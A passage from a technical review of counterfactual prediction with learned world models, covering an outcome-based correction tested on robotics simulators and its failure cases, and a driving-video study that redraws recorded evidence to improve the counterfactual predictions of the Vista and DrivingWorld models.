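where $Y(a)$ is the outcome of action $a$. The correction helps if $\rho$ is below 1 and does harm if it is above 1. For a current that is the same everywhere, $\rho$ is 0.

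The correction can fail when a motor is worn. Suppose the motor is equally likely to deliver all of a command or half of it, so the model predicts the average, 75%. A command of 4 moves the machine only 2 units, although the model predicted 3. For a command of −4, the model predicts −3 and the corrected answer is $2 + (-3 - 3) = -4$. The machine would actually move −2, so the correction doubles the error from 1 to 2. This happens because the wear scales the effect of the command instead of adding the same amount to every movement.

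On four simulators, the same trained models explained 86 to 96% of the variation in physical quantities with the correction and 38 to 46% without it. A predictor with an exact copy of the simulator but no access to the outcome explained only about half. Giving the models outcomes from other disturbances reduced the score to between −15% and 6%, so the improvement came from what happened in the particular event. For a simulated underwater vehicle, reaching 90 to 94% required 16 times as much data.

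The correction failed where the theory predicted it would. When the disturbance multiplied the commands to a simulated robotic hand, the score fell below zero, while the uncorrected models explained 41 to 42%. Contact also caused problems, because a small disturbance can determine whether a pusher touches a block.

The method also requires a short time step and a state representation in which the effects of the action and the disturbance add. The recorded actions must cover the alternative action, and whoever chose them must not have reacted to information unavailable to the model. A sailor who feels a current that is missing from the model's input and steers against it would violate this last condition. Recordings can reveal some violations, but they can't confirm that the disturbance and the action have separate effects.

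When the conditions hold, the corrected predictions can support better decisions in hindsight. After each event, a planner with the correction chose an action that would have reached the goal in that event 35 to 69% of the time. The rate was 9 to 25% for the uncorrected models and 14 to 23% for a planner that had the exact simulator but not the outcome.

The observed error helps with later actions only if the disturbance persists. When a fault lasted for the whole episode, the correction raised success over three steps from 4–25% to 11–51%. When each step had a new disturbance, the change was between −4 and 6 percentage points. Past frames can reveal a persistent disturbance, which an internal state could also record. But in a test where half the disturbance's variance persisted, giving the uncorrected models three past frames instead of one changed their scores by only −2.3 to 2.1 percentage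 points.

### Replaying a recorded drive

Zhang and colleagues tested the same distinction in driving videos. Suppose a car's camera records another car emerging from a side street, and an investigator asks what the camera would have recorded if the first car had accelerated. A driving model usually receives the new path and the video only up to the moment of the change, so its input may not show the other car emerging.

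They used a driving simulator to create 186 cases. For each case, they ran the same scene once with the original driving and once with the alternative. They also ran the alternative without the event. For example, the other car stayed in the side street. A prediction scores 1 if it matches the true alternative video and 0 if it matches the one without the event. A score of 0.5 means the prediction is equally similar to both.

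They then gave two existing models the missing evidence without retraining them. Their method estimates the distance of everything visible in the rest of the recording and redraws it from the camera's new position, and the model fills in what the recording didn't show. These are the scores with one of the two image encoders:

| Event | Vista, usual inputs | Vista, with evidence | DrivingWorld, usual inputs | DrivingWorld, with evidence |
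|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emerges from a side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Car ahead cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Car ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

Across both encoders, the overall scores rose from 0.24–0.38 to 0.64–0.70. The low scores with the usual inputs don't show that the models mispredict the effects of accelerating or braking. A model could predict the effect of every driving action correctly and still leave out a car that its inputs gave no sign of.

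Most of the improvement came from redrawing the recorded evidence, so the higher scores don't show better understanding either. With the encoder used in the table, the overall scores were already 0.68 and 0.67 before the models filled in the remaining areas.

Evidence from the wrong moment gave little benefit, with scores of 0.35 to 0.41. Evidence from a different episode with a similar event still scored 0.62 to 0.64, close to the 0.66 and 0.67 for the correct episode in the same test. A separate measure of visual difference detected the mismatch, rising from 0.225 to 0.564 for Vista and from 0.261 to 0.556 for DrivingWorld. The main score therefore indicates whether a similar event is present, but not whether the video depicts the right episode.

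The simulated traffic followed a fixed script, so the driver's new action changed the camera's position but not what anyone else did. This simplification is reasonable for about a second. Over a longer period, a pedestrian who would have stopped for a slower car would keep walking in the redrawn video.
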